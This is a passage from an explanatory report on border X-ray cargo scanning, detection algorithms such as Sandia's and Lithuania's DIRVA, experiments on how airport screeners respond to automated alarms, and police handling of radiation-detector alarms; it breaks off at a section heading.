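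From fiscal year 2020 through 2024, CBP's large scanners contributed to more than 8,400 discoveries of hidden people, drugs, weapons, ammunition and cash, according to GAO. That is about 1,700 a year, spread over many kinds of contraband, vehicle and scanner. CBP's stand-alone scanners cannot attach an officer's decision to an image, so the image files do not show which scans led to a seizure.

Sandia's own material contains two views of how serious this shortage is. A laboratory poster among Forrest's slides calls the lack of labelled data one of the largest hurdles. Forrest argued that data was not the problem, though access to it might be, because each developer can use a different collection. His team had spent about five weeks gathering scans by hand at three ports of entry. Both views can be right, since a company may be unable to get labelled images that a laboratory already has.

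Sandia stretches its supply by using software to insert contraband into ordinary scans. In one of Forrest's examples, this turned 250 images into 5,000. He also gives results for models that examined packed luggage:

| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 61% |
| Real only | 72% |
| Both | 77% |

Adding synthetic images to real ones raised accuracy by five percentage points, but synthetic images were a poor substitute for real ones. Accuracy combines missed threats and false alarms in one figure, so the results do not show which of the two improved. Results for vehicles, which have engines and mixed cargo, may differ from those for luggage.

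Differences between scanners make the shortage of labelled images worse. Scanners vary in beam energy, resolution and number of viewing angles, so the same package can look different in each. A model trained on one scanner's images may learn features that don't appear in another's. Developers therefore need labelled examples from every type of scanner, or a way to convert images from one type to another. Sandia developed sets of algorithms for several types and worked with most of the manufacturers.

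Tests can be small for the same reason. Forrest's slides include a result from the scanner maker Rapiscan, whose firearms software succeeded in 14 of 15 trials on staged images from four scanner models, with one false alarm. That result is compatible with a true positive rate from about 68% to nearly 100%. Calculating a false positive rate would require knowing how many harmless images the software examined.

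### From the lane to the booth

Until 2020, CBP generally scanned a vehicle only after an officer had interviewed the driver and decided to look further. It has since begun installing drive-through scanners ahead of the inspection booths. GAO describes the new sequence:

1. The vehicle drives through the scanner. Cars pass through a low-energy portal with everyone still inside. Trucks pass through a multi-energy portal, which uses low-energy X-rays on the cab and a range of energies on the trailer, so the driver can stay in the seat.
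2. The scanner sends the image to a command centre, where an officer checks it for anomalies.
3. That officer sends a decision to the primary officer, who works in the booth. If the image needs following up, the primary officer refers the vehicle to secondary inspection.
4. If the image looks clear, the primary officer still interviews the driver, checks documents and may refer the vehicle for other reasons.
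5. In secondary inspection, officers narrow down the location of the anomaly with dogs and handheld devices. They may then unload the vehicle or take parts of it apart.

The officer at the command centre can therefore have a vehicle searched but cannot admit one. Software that highlighted suspicious areas would help with the second step. Software that cleared images by itself would replace the officer at that step, though the primary officer would still see the driver.

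Scanners at rail crossings image every container as a train rolls slowly past, and officers may stop the train if they find an anomaly.

### How much traffic CBP scans

By February 2025, 52 of the 153 large scanners that CBP planned for land crossings were fully operational. *Border Security* (Benedict, 2026), GAO's testimony to Congress, gives the change in scanning rates from 2020 to 2024. The table adds GAO's figures for February 2025 and the targets that a senior CBP official gave at the same hearing in *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation* (Sabatino, 2026).

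| Share scanned at the southwest border | Fiscal year 2020 | Fiscal year 2024 | February 2025 | Target for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger vehicles | 2% | 8% | 9% | 40% |
| Commercial vehicles | 16% | 27% | 32% | 70% |

The targets match what CBP had earlier described as its maximum capacity once all the planned southwest scanners were in place. Reaching them would also require enough officers and working machines. Officials at all four field offices that had scanners ahead of the booths told GAO they did not always have enough staff to use the scanners fully. At one port, some truck scanners were unused when GAO visited because the officers who were needed to read the images had not arrived.

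Breakdowns cause further gaps. CBP wants each large scanner to be available 95% of the time, but only 51% of them met that target in fiscal year 2024, and average availability was 90%. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that the DHS inspector general found 166 of the 361 large scanners installed along the Mexican border were not operational at the time of its review. The two sets of figures may not cover the same machines or define availability in the same way.

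More scanners will not necessarily close the gap. CBP estimated that it would need 434 new systems, costing nearly $2 billion, to scan all land traffic on both borders. Its plans left out nine southwest crossings that handle 38% of that border's passenger vehicles. The busiest of these had too little space ahead of the booths. Installation has also cost more than expected. The estimate for one truck scanner rose from $1.3 million in 2020 to an average of $4.1 million in 2023.

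GAO also examined how CBP judges the programme. In 2015 CBP had three main performance measures: the 95% availability target, inspecting all "high-risk" commercial vehicles and containers, and maintaining "100 percent inspection" of targeted cargo and mail. CBP had never reported results for the last two. Its officials had no clear definition of "high-risk" and did not know what the third measure meant.

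In January 2026, CBP officials told GAO that they had replaced both measures with the average length of a breakdown and the average time between breakdowns, and GAO closed its recommendation. The new measures are easy to define and useful for managing maintenance contracts, but all three measures now describe how reliably the machines run. None of them covers how much high-risk traffic CBP scans or how often its officers recognise contraband in an image.

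### The American algorithms, from contract to request

Some of the software existed before CBP had a way to use it. Sandia finished an anomaly detection algorithm for multi-energy portals around March 2022. In July 2023 Forrest announced that "The Algorithms are DONE" but complained that they had no pathway to deployment. He rated them at level 5 on the nine-level scale US agencies use for technology readiness, roughly the stage of trials in realistic conditions.

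CBP planned its own pilot for 2023 to 2024, according to a 2022 privacy document described in FedScoop's *CBP still working toward anomaly detection algorithms at the border*. CBP would give companies about a million images of trucks and cars to develop their systems. One planned algorithm would only determine whether a trailer was empty.

DHS's *Anomaly Detection Algorithm Statement of Work (SOW)* (2023) let contractors offer software to find anomalies, recognise altered vehicles, compare cargo with its declared tariff category or detect specific items. The long-term aim was "autonomous image analysis for low-risk trade and travel", with software helping officers on high-risk and complex images. In September 2023, DHS (2023) told Congress that anomaly detection models would provide "a comprehensive first-line review".

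That year CBP awarded three contracts for algorithms and a fourth for an independent review. In early 2025, a CBP spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency was still working with the companies to train the algorithms and move them from testing to operational readiness. In September, GAO said CBP's wider effort to integrate its scanners and software was in the early stages of evaluation. Sabatino told Congress in January 2026 that officers at command centres reviewed the images in real time. She described AI that would reduce this work as a future investment, part of more than $1 billion that CBP had set aside for scanners, AI and related needs.

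At the end of April 2026, CBP asked companies what they could offer, with responses due by 30 May. Washington Technology's *CBP seeks AI solutions to keep pace with rising volumes* (2026) reports that CBP's scanners were producing tens of thousands of images a day and that the agency wanted performance figures for each product. CBP wanted algorithms that would connect to its own data systems rather than a complete proprietary platform. The trade news site MeriTalk adds that CBP was interested in tools that highlight parts of an image and assign risk scores, with officers still making the decisions.

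A request for information is market research and does not commit the agency to anything. CBP was again asking what such software could do three years after it began awarding contracts. In spring 2026, officers were still reading the images in routine inspections, and CBP publicly described AI as something to test or add later.

The 2026 request put more emphasis on officers than the 2023 plan did, which affects both workload and safety. Software that only highlights suspicious areas may help catch more contraband, but it saves little time because officers still look at every image. Letting software clear low-risk images saves a lot of time, but officers don't see any it clears by mistake.

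Suppose a port scans a million vehicles, of which 100 carry contraband. The software clears the 80% with the lowest scores, including five of the vehicles carrying contraband. If officers would have spent 30 seconds on each cleared image, they save about 6,700 hours. Whether detection falls depends on how many of those five an officer would have spotted, and on whether officers use the saved time to examine the other 200,000 images more carefully.

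A supplier could truthfully advertise that 99.999% of the vehicles its software cleared were clean. But software that cleared 80% of vehicles at random would score 99.99%, while letting through 80 of the 100 contraband loads. The two differ clearly in the share of contraband vehicles they clear, which is 5% for the supplier's software and 80% for the random software.

### Why seizures are not a detection rate

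Sabatino told Congress that the effectiveness of CBP's scanners "is clear". She cited more than 17 million scans of sea containers, rail cars and vehicles in fiscal year 2025, which led officers to 110,000 pounds of narcotics, about $2.2 million in cash and 66 hidden passengers. These results show that the scanners help officers find contraband, but the share they find is unknown because nobody knows how much went through.

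According to GAO, the new low-energy drive-through portals played a part in 48 seizures from passenger vehicles between May 2024 and May 2025. This count doesn't give the true positive rate, because the number of scanned vehicles that carried contraband is unknown. If 60 had carried it, the rate would be 80%, but if 4,800 had, it would be 1%. Seizures can also rise because CBP scans more vehicles or because smugglers send more drugs, even if officers become no better at reading images.

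Weight is an even less stable measure. The 48 seizures from passenger vehicles included about 1,100 kilograms of drugs, while 34 that involved the truck scanners included 9,400 kilograms. The average truck seizure therefore weighed about 12 times as much as the average car seizure. One seizure in Texas in November 2025 weighed nearly 2,000 pounds, almost 2% of the previous year's total.

US Customs and Border Protection has reported that scans of about 2% of passenger vehicles produced over 90% of its drug seizures from fiscal year 2017 through 2021. Officers had already picked out those vehicles as suspicious, and the other 98% were not scanned, so these figures don't mean that the scanners catch 90% of drugs or that scanning every vehicle would multiply seizures by fifty.

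Even the scanners' share of seizures is uncertain. CBP seized 192,701 pounds of drugs at southwest land ports in fiscal year 2025. If all 110,000 pounds in Sabatino's testimony came from those ports, they would be only 57% of that total. The older figure may count seizures instead of weight, or cover different ports. In a letter to CBP in June 2026, Senator Hassan (2026) asked what share of drug seizures at land ports had involved scanners in each of the past five years. She also asked what percentage of traffic CBP was now scanning and how much of its equipment was idle.

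The records are more useful for estimating false positives. Images from the new scanners led to almost 28,000 referrals of passenger vehicles in fiscal year 2024. CBP scanned 8% of the roughly 76 million passenger vehicles at the southwest border that year, or about 6.1 million, so its officers referred about 0.5% of those scanned. The true figure is somewhat higher, because some of the 6.1 million scans were in secondary inspection. Including trucks, there were about 43,000 referrals, compared with 82 seizures in the partly overlapping year to May 2025. That suggests a positive predictive value of about 0.2%, or one seizure for about every 500 referrals.

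These rates give developers a target. Software with a false positive rate of 2% would raise about 122,000 alarms on the same 6.1 million scans, more than four times the number of officers' referrals. Officers could dismiss many of these alarms on screen, but each one would take time to review.

CBP could partly check for missed threats by using contraband that officers find by other means. If a dog or a tip leads to drugs in a vehicle that has already been scanned, CBP could look up whether the officer at the command centre cleared the image. Developers could also run their software on that image. The sample would be imperfect, since drugs that dogs find may differ from drugs that nobody finds, but it would not be limited to contraband found through scanning. CBP would first need to link images to decisions and search results. It is seeking a common image viewer that could do this, and closed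 its first request for proposals in January 2025.

### DIRVA in Lithuania

Lithuania has gone further than CBP in putting such software into daily use, though on a much smaller scale. *Smarter Screening*, a World Trade Organization case study, describes DIRVA, a system that Lithuanian Customs built with the technology company Novian. When all its border posts are open, the agency has about 1,000 X-ray images of trucks and railway wagons to review each day. Analysts at headquarters have up to 30 minutes to review a whole train, which can have about 60 wagons.

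Much of the work used to be clerical. Analysts matched each scan with a customs declaration by comparing wagon numbers, documents and dates. The posts used scanners from different manufacturers, whose software identified wagons in different ways. Even if an analyst read the image correctly, a matching error could send inspectors to the wrong wagon and let the suspicious one through.

DIRVA opens a case for each scan and takes it through these steps:

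1. It checks the image quality and, if the image is unusable, gives a reason for scanning again.
2. It sorts the vehicle into one of nine categories and selects an image model suited to that type.
3. It reads the vehicle or wagon number from the images, comparing both sides of a wagon where possible, and finds the matching declaration.
4. It looks for anomalies, gives the vehicle a risk score as a percentage and draws a box around any suspected undeclared item.
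5. It ranks the vehicles by risk so that analysts can start with the highest.

An analyst makes the final decision on whether to repeat a scan or open a vehicle. The database stores the model's output and the analyst's actions, so supervisors can later see when the two disagreed.

The ranking changes how analysts spend their time. An analyst with 30 minutes to inspect 60 wagons can spend 30 seconds on each. If the analyst spends three minutes on each of the six highest-ranked wagons, only about 13 seconds remain for each of the others. This is a better use of time if the ranking is reliable. But if DIRVA gives a wagon with contraband a low score, that wagon gets less than half the attention it would have had without the software, and the low score may also make the analyst less suspicious.

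After a physical search, customs enters the result in DIRVA, where staff can use it to measure performance and retrain the models. Analysts mostly send high-ranked vehicles for search. As with cargo risk scores, this means staff will learn little about low-ranked vehicles unless customs also searches some of them at random.

The project took about two years and cost about €2.2 million, including tax, warranty and maintenance, with one week of training for users. Spread over five years at 1,000 images a day, that is about €1.20 an image. These figures don't measure accuracy. To judge DIRVA's detection, another customs service would want its true positive rate on known contraband and its false positive rate on ordinary traffic, separately for trucks and trains. It would also want to know how often the software misreads wagon numbers, and how many searches find something compared with before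 DIRVA. The time saved on paperwork could justify the cost even if the image models added little, but only separate measurements would show which part of the system was helping.

### How often ordinary cargo looks like a nuclear threat

In *Analysis of the Frequency and Detectability of Objects Resembling Nuclear/Radiological Threats*, Henderson (2019) measured false positives on 122,500 X-ray images of containers that entered a European port by rail. He wanted to know whether an ordinary high-energy cargo scanner could pick out nuclear threats by size and density alone, without equipment designed for the purpose.

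Henderson's software needed no training on examples. He first simulated how various threats would appear in the scanner's images. The software then marked every part of each real image that was denser than a set level and measured each connected region. It raised an alarm for a container if the largest region was at least as big as the simulated threat. Henderson assumed that none of the real containers held a nuclear threat, so he counted every alarm as a false positive.

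For a broad class of threats, including assembled nuclear weapons, the false positive rate was about 2% or less. Some of the false alarms came from parts of the container frame that the software had failed to crop out of the image. Henderson expected that fixing this could bring the rate below 1% for the larger objects. Some other materials looked too much like ordinary cargo for this method, and he recommended more specialised screening for them.

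The 2% false positive rate comes from real cargo, but the detection results rely on simulated threats. Henderson set his thresholds from the modelled appearance of each threat, so the method detects these threats by design if the model is accurate. He suggested confirming this with images of real objects, possibly in a classified setting. The false positive rate also comes from only one port and one scanner. About a fifth of the containers were empty, and a port that ships ore from a nearby mine could have far more dense cargo.

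A false-positive rate of 2% would be workable at some ports and too high at others. CBP images about 600,000 sea containers each year, so that rate would produce about 12,000 false positives. Imaging all 12 million containers would produce 240,000. Henderson notes that cargo security schemes have usually tried to flag no more than about 3% of containers.

He proposed using the images alongside radiation portal monitors, since enough shielding to hide a strong radiation source from a monitor would appear in the image as a large dense object. At the 1.66% nuisance alarm rate estimated for portal monitors at seaports, between 2% and 3.7% of containers would set off at least one of the two systems, depending on how much their false positives overlap. Heavy loads of tile or granite could set off both.

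Henderson argued that these results were good enough to justify reconsidering the emphasis on developing specialised nuclear detectors. Customs agencies already buy cargo scanners to find drugs and stowaways, so a nuclear check could run on images they collect anyway. The main added burden would be the time officers spend on its false positives.

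## Experiments on how X-ray screeners use automated advice

CBP has asked companies for software that highlights parts of an X-ray image and leaves the decision to an officer. An officer using this software does better than the software alone only if they dismiss false alarms or spot missed threats, without rejecting too many correct alarms. Legal requirements for human oversight depend on the same abilities.

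The most direct evidence comes from airports, where researchers gave professional screeners simulated images of passenger bags and controlled how often the software's advice was right. This literature includes no comparable experiment with cargo scans. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research, introduces an international study of cargo screeners, but the study concerned training, not automated advice.

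### Compliance, reliance and the cry-wolf effect

Researchers use two measures of how people respond to automated advice. Compliance is the share of the software's alarms on which the officer also reports a threat. Reliance is the share of alarm-free images that the officer clears. Both measures include cases in which the software is wrong, so 100% is not the ideal score for either.

| Software's advice | Officer follows it | Officer overrules it |
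|---|---|---|
| Correct alarm | Finds the threat | Misses the threat |
| False alarm | Orders a needless search (commission error) | Clears the item |
| No alarm, harmless item | Clears the item | Orders a needless search |
| No alarm, threat present | Misses the threat (omission error) | Finds the threat |

Automation bias leads people to act on false alarms and to miss what the software did not flag, the two errors named in the table. The cry-wolf effect reduces compliance, because people start to ignore alarms, including correct ones, after many false ones.

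One officer can show both tendencies. In the earlier example of ten million containers, only one alarm in 22,000 was real, and among containers without an alarm, one in 9.8 million held a threat. An officer would learn from experience to doubt the system's alarms but trust it when it raised none.

### Three aids with different error rates

*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) reports an experiment in which 122 airport screeners searched simulated bags for guns, knives and explosives. The experiment compared three versions of an aid that drew red frames around possible explosives.

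| Aid | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of airport equipment at the time | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Typical equipment, active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

With the first of the aids, screeners dismissed about half of the correct alarms on the explosives that were hardest to recognise, so they detected fewer of these than the software did alone. Complete bombs were easier to recognise because trained screeners know what the components look like. Screeners detected 79% to 88% of complete bombs whichever aid they had, far more than the two less sensitive aids flagged.

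CASRA interprets the dismissed alarms as a strong cry-wolf effect and notes that compliance closely matched the positive predictive value. That match alone does not show distrust, because a perfect screener, who accepted every correct alarm and dismissed every false one, would also comply with 30% of alarms if 30% were correct.

The dismissed correct alarms are better evidence, but screeners may have dismissed them either because they had stopped taking the frames seriously or because they looked carefully and saw nothing dangerous. They accepted correct alarms more often than false ones, so they were not ignoring frames at random. An aid with fewer false alarms would reduce distrust, but it would not make a threat easier to recognise.

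Screeners also dismissed most of the false alarms from the first of the three aids, so they sent about the same share of harmless bags for further search with each aid.

### When the image is harder to read

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested 100 screeners on X-ray images of electronic devices, some of which contained simulated threats. One group saw the devices in separate trays without an aid, a second saw the same trays with an aid, and a third saw the devices inside packed bags with the aid. Each screener judged 384 images and had up to 15 seconds for each.

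Explosives appeared in 16 of the images (4.2%). The aid flagged 12 of these images, along with 34 harmless ones. The first two rows of the table are the researchers' results, and the other percentages are calculated from them.

| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms that screeners accepted | 58% | 46% |
| Unflagged explosives that screeners found | 40% | 18% |
| All explosives found by screeners with the aid | 54% | 39% |
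| All explosives flagged by the aid alone | 75% | 75% |
| All explosives found if staff searched every flagged item | 85% | 80% |

For the trays, screeners found 58% of 12 flagged explosives and 40% of four unflagged ones, or about 8.6 out of 16. The last row assumes that a search always finds the explosive and that screeners treat unflagged images as before.

When the devices were in trays, screeners who had the aid found more explosives than those without it, but they did worse than the software alone.

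Huegli and colleagues attribute screeners' failure to find unflagged explosives to excessive reliance on the aid. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on dismissed alarms. Each group saw only four images of unflagged explosives, and these may have been difficult for anyone. Screeners without the aid also missed many explosives, finding fewer than 54% of all the explosives they were shown. No group searched packed bags without the aid, so the experiment cannot show how many of the unflagged explosives screeners missed because of it.

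The researchers recommend searching every flagged bag. An earlier experiment at two international airports supports this. Automatic referral led to better detection than on-screen checking or no aid, but also to slightly more false alarms. Screeners with less than a year's experience gained most from the aid.

Automatic referral is practical only if the software raises few false alarms. CASRA considers searching 20% of bags impractical, but cites simulations in which a checkpoint could search 5% without extra staff. The limit may be much lower at a port, where unpacking one container can take hours.

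### An alarm in the wrong place

An alarm can also distract an officer from a different threat in the same image. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* with 112 screeners, 99 of whom were included in the analysis. Each screener judged 534 images, of which 12% contained bombs, 6% guns and 6% knives.

The aid looked only for explosives and flagged 48 of the 64 bombs. It also drew 32 wrong frames, which the researchers placed differently for each group:

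- The first group saw them on harmless images.
- The second saw them on images that had a gun or knife somewhere else.
- The third saw half of each kind.

The miss rate for knives was about eight percentage points higher when some frames marked the wrong part of the image. Screeners took no longer to respond, and the researchers suggest that some stopped searching once they had dealt with the frame. The effect was less consistent for guns, which are easier to recognise. Only half of the knife images in the group with misplaced frames actually had one, so the harm on those images may be larger than the average.

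The results for bombs were much better than in the experiment with electronic devices. Screeners found 90% to 93% of the bombs, compared with 75% for the aid alone, because they recognised most of those it missed. All three groups had an aid, so the experiment does not show how well the screeners would have done without one.

These experiments suggest that a human check helps most when officers can recognise the threat themselves. When they can't, they tend to reject correct alarms and fail to spot threats that the software misses. Cargo scans are cluttered too, so the results for packed bags may be more relevant to customs. A customs service could test this by measuring how well its officers detect each type of contraband without the software.

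### Frames, grades and hidden images

The format of the advice may also matter. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared three formats in a simulated subway checkpoint where 30% of bags contained a forbidden item. In the first, software that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time labelled each image "Danger" or "Safe" and drew a frame around any item it detected. The second added two less confident messages. The third hid the images labelled "Safe", so participants checked only the rest.

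At the 90% level, the graded messages had these meanings:

| Message | Images with a forbidden item | Harmless images | Share with a forbidden item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 24 | 3 | 89% |
| Warning | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Possible safe | 2 | 7 | 22% |
| Safe | 1 | 56 | 2% |

The two-message version merges the first two rows into one message and the last two into another, so the graded version always gives at least as much information. But participants at the 90% level did worse with the graded version. Zhou measured performance by d′, the distance in standard deviations between the bell curves for harmless and dangerous items, which was about 3.3 in the container example. The software alone scored 2.56, participants with graded messages averaged 1.87, and those with two messages scored about 11% higher than the software.

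These results come from 18 graduate students, six at each level of reliability, so they are a weak basis for choosing a format. Zhou also excluded one student for being less accurate than the software. Such exclusions make human checking look better compared with the software alone.

The meaning of a grade, like that of a percentage score on a vehicle scan, depends on the base rate. If one bag in 1,000 held a forbidden item, a "Danger" grade from the same software would be correct about 2% of the time instead of 89%.

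The version that hid "Safe" images concealed three of every 30 forbidden items when the software was 90% reliable and nine when it was 70% reliable. Students rated hiding most highly at 90% reliability and trusted it least at the lower levels. Zhou did not compare detection in this format with detection in the others, because hiding images changes the task.

An agency could also show the advice only after the officer has recorded a first judgement, which none of these experiments tried. Misplaced frames could not distract the officer during the first search, and the agency would get a record of how well officers do without help. However, each image would take longer, and officers could still reject correct advice.

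Airports are moving towards showing officers only the images that software flags. Smiths Detection (2026), a scanner manufacturer, announced European certification for software that detects prohibited items and said this "clears the way for alarm-only screening". The European Civil Aviation Conference's list of certified systems (ECAC, 2026) also includes software from SeeTrue. Under alarm-only screening, officers rely entirely on the software to clear the remaining images. In the 2025 experiment with misplaced frames, this approach would have limited bomb detection to 75%, instead of the 90% or more that screeners achieved. Newer software may miss fewer threats, but an airport would need to check how many of the missed threats its officers would have caught.

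Researchers have started to study screeners who use this newer software. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) announced an eye-tracking experiment on how long screeners look at threats with and without the software, but had no results yet. Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025), in *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, tested whether giving 33 screeners facts about the software improved their understanding of it and trust in it. But trust ratings may be a poor guide to behaviour, since Huegli and colleagues found no significant correlation between screeners' ratings and their compliance or reliance in the experiment with electronic devices.

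### Rare targets and the decision to say "clear"

Officers also miss rare threats when they work without software. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage task. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, participants' miss rate was four times as high when 1% of images contained a target as when 50% did.

Wolfe's team later tested newly trained airport screeners on five sets of bags. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that prohibited items were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners detected more in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

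Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to distinguish targets from harmless items did not change consistently. They moved to a different point on the same ROC curve. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

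This shift is natural but dangerous. Suppose a screener has a d′ of 2.5 and uses the threshold that gives the most correct answers. If half of the bags contain a threat, the screener catches 89% of threats and flags 11% of harmless bags. If only 1% contain one, the screener flags 0.1% of harmless bags and misses 72% of threats, but is right more than 99% of the time. An agency that considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm would want the screener to keep the original threshold even when only 1% of bags contain a threat.

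Habit may also contribute, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can get used to giving the "no target" response and give it too quickly. Fatigue seems less important over short periods. In an experiment described in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, screeners' performance did not drop over an hour of work, with or without breaks, but changes in target frequency shifted their threshold.

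The size of the effect is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in smaller studies, which can be a sign that researchers publish striking results more readily. Shifts were also larger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right. Screeners rarely get such feedback at work, so laboratory studies that provide it may exaggerate the effect.

Most attempts to help people detect rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven remedies that Wolfe's team tried, including slowing responses and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms.

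### Threats projected into real images

Many airports increase the number of targets screeners see with threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of weapons or bombs into the images of real bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system reveals whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the screener checks the image again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the method gives screeners practice and feedback that real threats are too rare to provide.

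Projection also measures screeners' performance, because the location of each inserted threat is known. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed almost 1.2 million projections to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Threats appeared in 2.9% of images.

They first asked how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, as opposed to chance. If a test has reliability r and an agency makes it k times as long, the new reliability is

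**k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)**.

In the first half-year, 93 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for comparing groups. Doubling the number of projections would raise the reliability to 0.82. By the last half-year, reaching 0.7 took 189 projections per screener, because most screeners had similarly high scores. The researchers could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the stored images.

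The study also tested whether projection scores predicted performance with real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to take prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners caught 79%. Screeners with higher projection scores did better in these tests too. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of catching the item.

Screeners caught a larger share of projected threats than of real test items, so a screener who scores 90% on projections may not find 90% of real threats. Some projections are too easy to spot because they look artificial. Buser and colleagues cite research in which screeners considered about a third of them unrealistic. The system also recorded no usable false alarm rate, so screeners could raise their scores by reporting more threats without getting better at recognising them.

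Projection, the insertion of extra images with known targets, may be more useful for measuring performance than for improving detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found in an experiment that projection did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

### From frequent targets to threats that may never come

Threats are much more common in these experiments than at a border. The stated error rates of the 2020 aids imply that 8% to 9% of those images contained explosives. The table below applies the same error rates to lower threat frequencies.

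| Share of images with explosives | Correct alarms, aid with 20% false positives | Correct alarms, aid with 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| About 8–9% (experiment) | 30% | 50% |
| 1–2% (airport, including tests and projections) | 4–8% | 11–20% |
| One in a million | 1 in 230,000 | 1 in 83,000 |

If compliance keeps falling as the share of alarms that are correct falls, officers at work will reject more correct alarms than screeners did in the laboratory. But the experiment compared only shares of 30% and 50%, so it gives no basis for estimating compliance at 4%, let alone at one in 230,000.

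Research on rare targets has a similar gap. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2% to 5% of images, and few went below 1%. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* examines rarer targets using millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game, and found that players detected the rarest items very poorly. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that the data included about 200 million trials. The pattern fits the laboratory results, but the players were not officers responsible for a real checkpoint.

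Requiring a search after every alarm prevents officers from dismissing alarms on screen, and CBP already has such a rule for radiation alarms. The cry-wolf effect could still weaken the search itself, because an officer who has opened thousands of harmless loads may search the next one less carefully. None of these experiments tested the people who carry out searches.

A customs agency could measure some of these effects by projecting images of contraband into its own cargo images. It could put an alarm frame on some of the projected items and leave others unmarked, to measure separately how officers respond to correct alarms and to threats the software misses. Projecting items into 2% of the sea containers that CBP images each year would produce about 12,000 tests, enough to give 120 officers 100 each. Images of a nuclear device would still have to be simulated, so the scores would measure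 only how well officers recognise the simulated version.

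## Radiation alarms handled by police and fire services

Officers at a port or airport can hold a truck or a bag at a checkpoint until they know what set off an alarm. Police officers and firefighters carry radiation detectors too, but theirs can go off anywhere, and the source is often a person.

Most police and fire responders who handle radiation alarms carry a personal radiation detector about the size of a mobile phone. According to GAO's *Nuclear Terrorism Prevention* (2024), the detector flashes, beeps or vibrates when radiation rises and usually shows the intensity on a scale from zero to nine, but it cannot identify the source. In October 2026, the Massachusetts Department of Fire Services announced federally funded detectors for 200 of the state's hazardous-materials technicians (*Grant Program Delivers 200 Personal Radiation Detectors to DFS Hazmat Technicians*, 2026).

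GAO reports that in October 2023 an off-duty Houston police officer's radiation detector went off on a highway where it had gone off before. He left the highway, traced the radiation to a scrapyard and contacted the regional reporting system, which sent the bomb squad and alerted the FBI and the state health department. Searchers found four discarded devices containing caesium-137, which is common in industrial gauges but which terrorists could also use in a dirty bomb.

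### From the alarm to an answer

Most alarms involve someone passing by. A training course for officers at checkpoints, *Alarm Interdiction and Adjudication*, sets out what to do with a driver and vehicle:

1. Move the driver at least 10 metres from the vehicle and scan each separately, to confirm the reading and find out which of them caused it. If the reading is very high, call a radiation safety specialist.
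2. Ask whether the driver has recently had medical treatment involving a radioactive material.
3. Hold an identifier, a larger hand-held detector that measures gamma-ray energies, close to the driver for five minutes. Its software names the likely isotope, meaning the particular radioactive form of an element.
4. If the isotope is a medical one and fits the driver's account, tell the driver so, then inspect the vehicle as well.
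5. Walk around the vehicle with the identifier. If one spot gives a high reading, take five-minute measurements there and a metre away, and compare the result with the shipping documents.
6. If the source is still unexplained, detain the driver and vehicle and call a supervisor, who can have the data sent to specialists.

### Patients who set off alarms

Doctors inject radioactive medicines to produce images of the heart, bones and other organs. The medicines emit gamma rays that have to leave the body to reach the hospital's camera, so the rays can also reach a police detector after the patient goes home.

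How long this lasts depends on the isotope's effective half-life, the time decay and excretion together take to halve the amount in the body. The table uses half-lives listed in *An analysis of gamma-ray data collected at traffic intersections in Northern Virginia* (Hoteling, Moore and colleagues, 2021).

| Isotope | Effective half-life | Left after a day | Left after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorine-18 | 110 minutes | 0.01% | Almost none |
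| Technetium-99m | 4 hours | 1.6% | Almost none |
| Thallium-201 | 3 days | 79% | 20% |
| Iodine-131 | 7.6 days | 91% | 53% |

A patient treated with iodine-131 could therefore set off detectors on the way to work for days.

A mistaken stop takes up the patient's time and intrudes on their privacy. The measurement takes five minutes, and the officer then inspects the vehicle. The course's alarm log has spaces for the patient's name, address and telephone number, the doctor's name, and the type and date of treatment. Patients who would rather not discuss an illness with the police have a strong reason to do so, because officers detain people whose readings they cannot explain. The course does not estimate the burden of a stop on patients or police. If two officers spend 15 minutes on a stop, it takes half an hour of police working time.

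The stop may also be unlawful. An official in one US region told GAO that under state law, an alarm from a personal detector is not probable cause to stop or search someone. The region had therefore not been giving the detectors to its police. It asked for pocket detectors that can identify the isotope, so that officers would know more before deciding whether to detain anyone. These detectors cost more, are harder to use and require extra training. Federal officials planned a trial with the region in 2024.

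### How an identifier names an isotope

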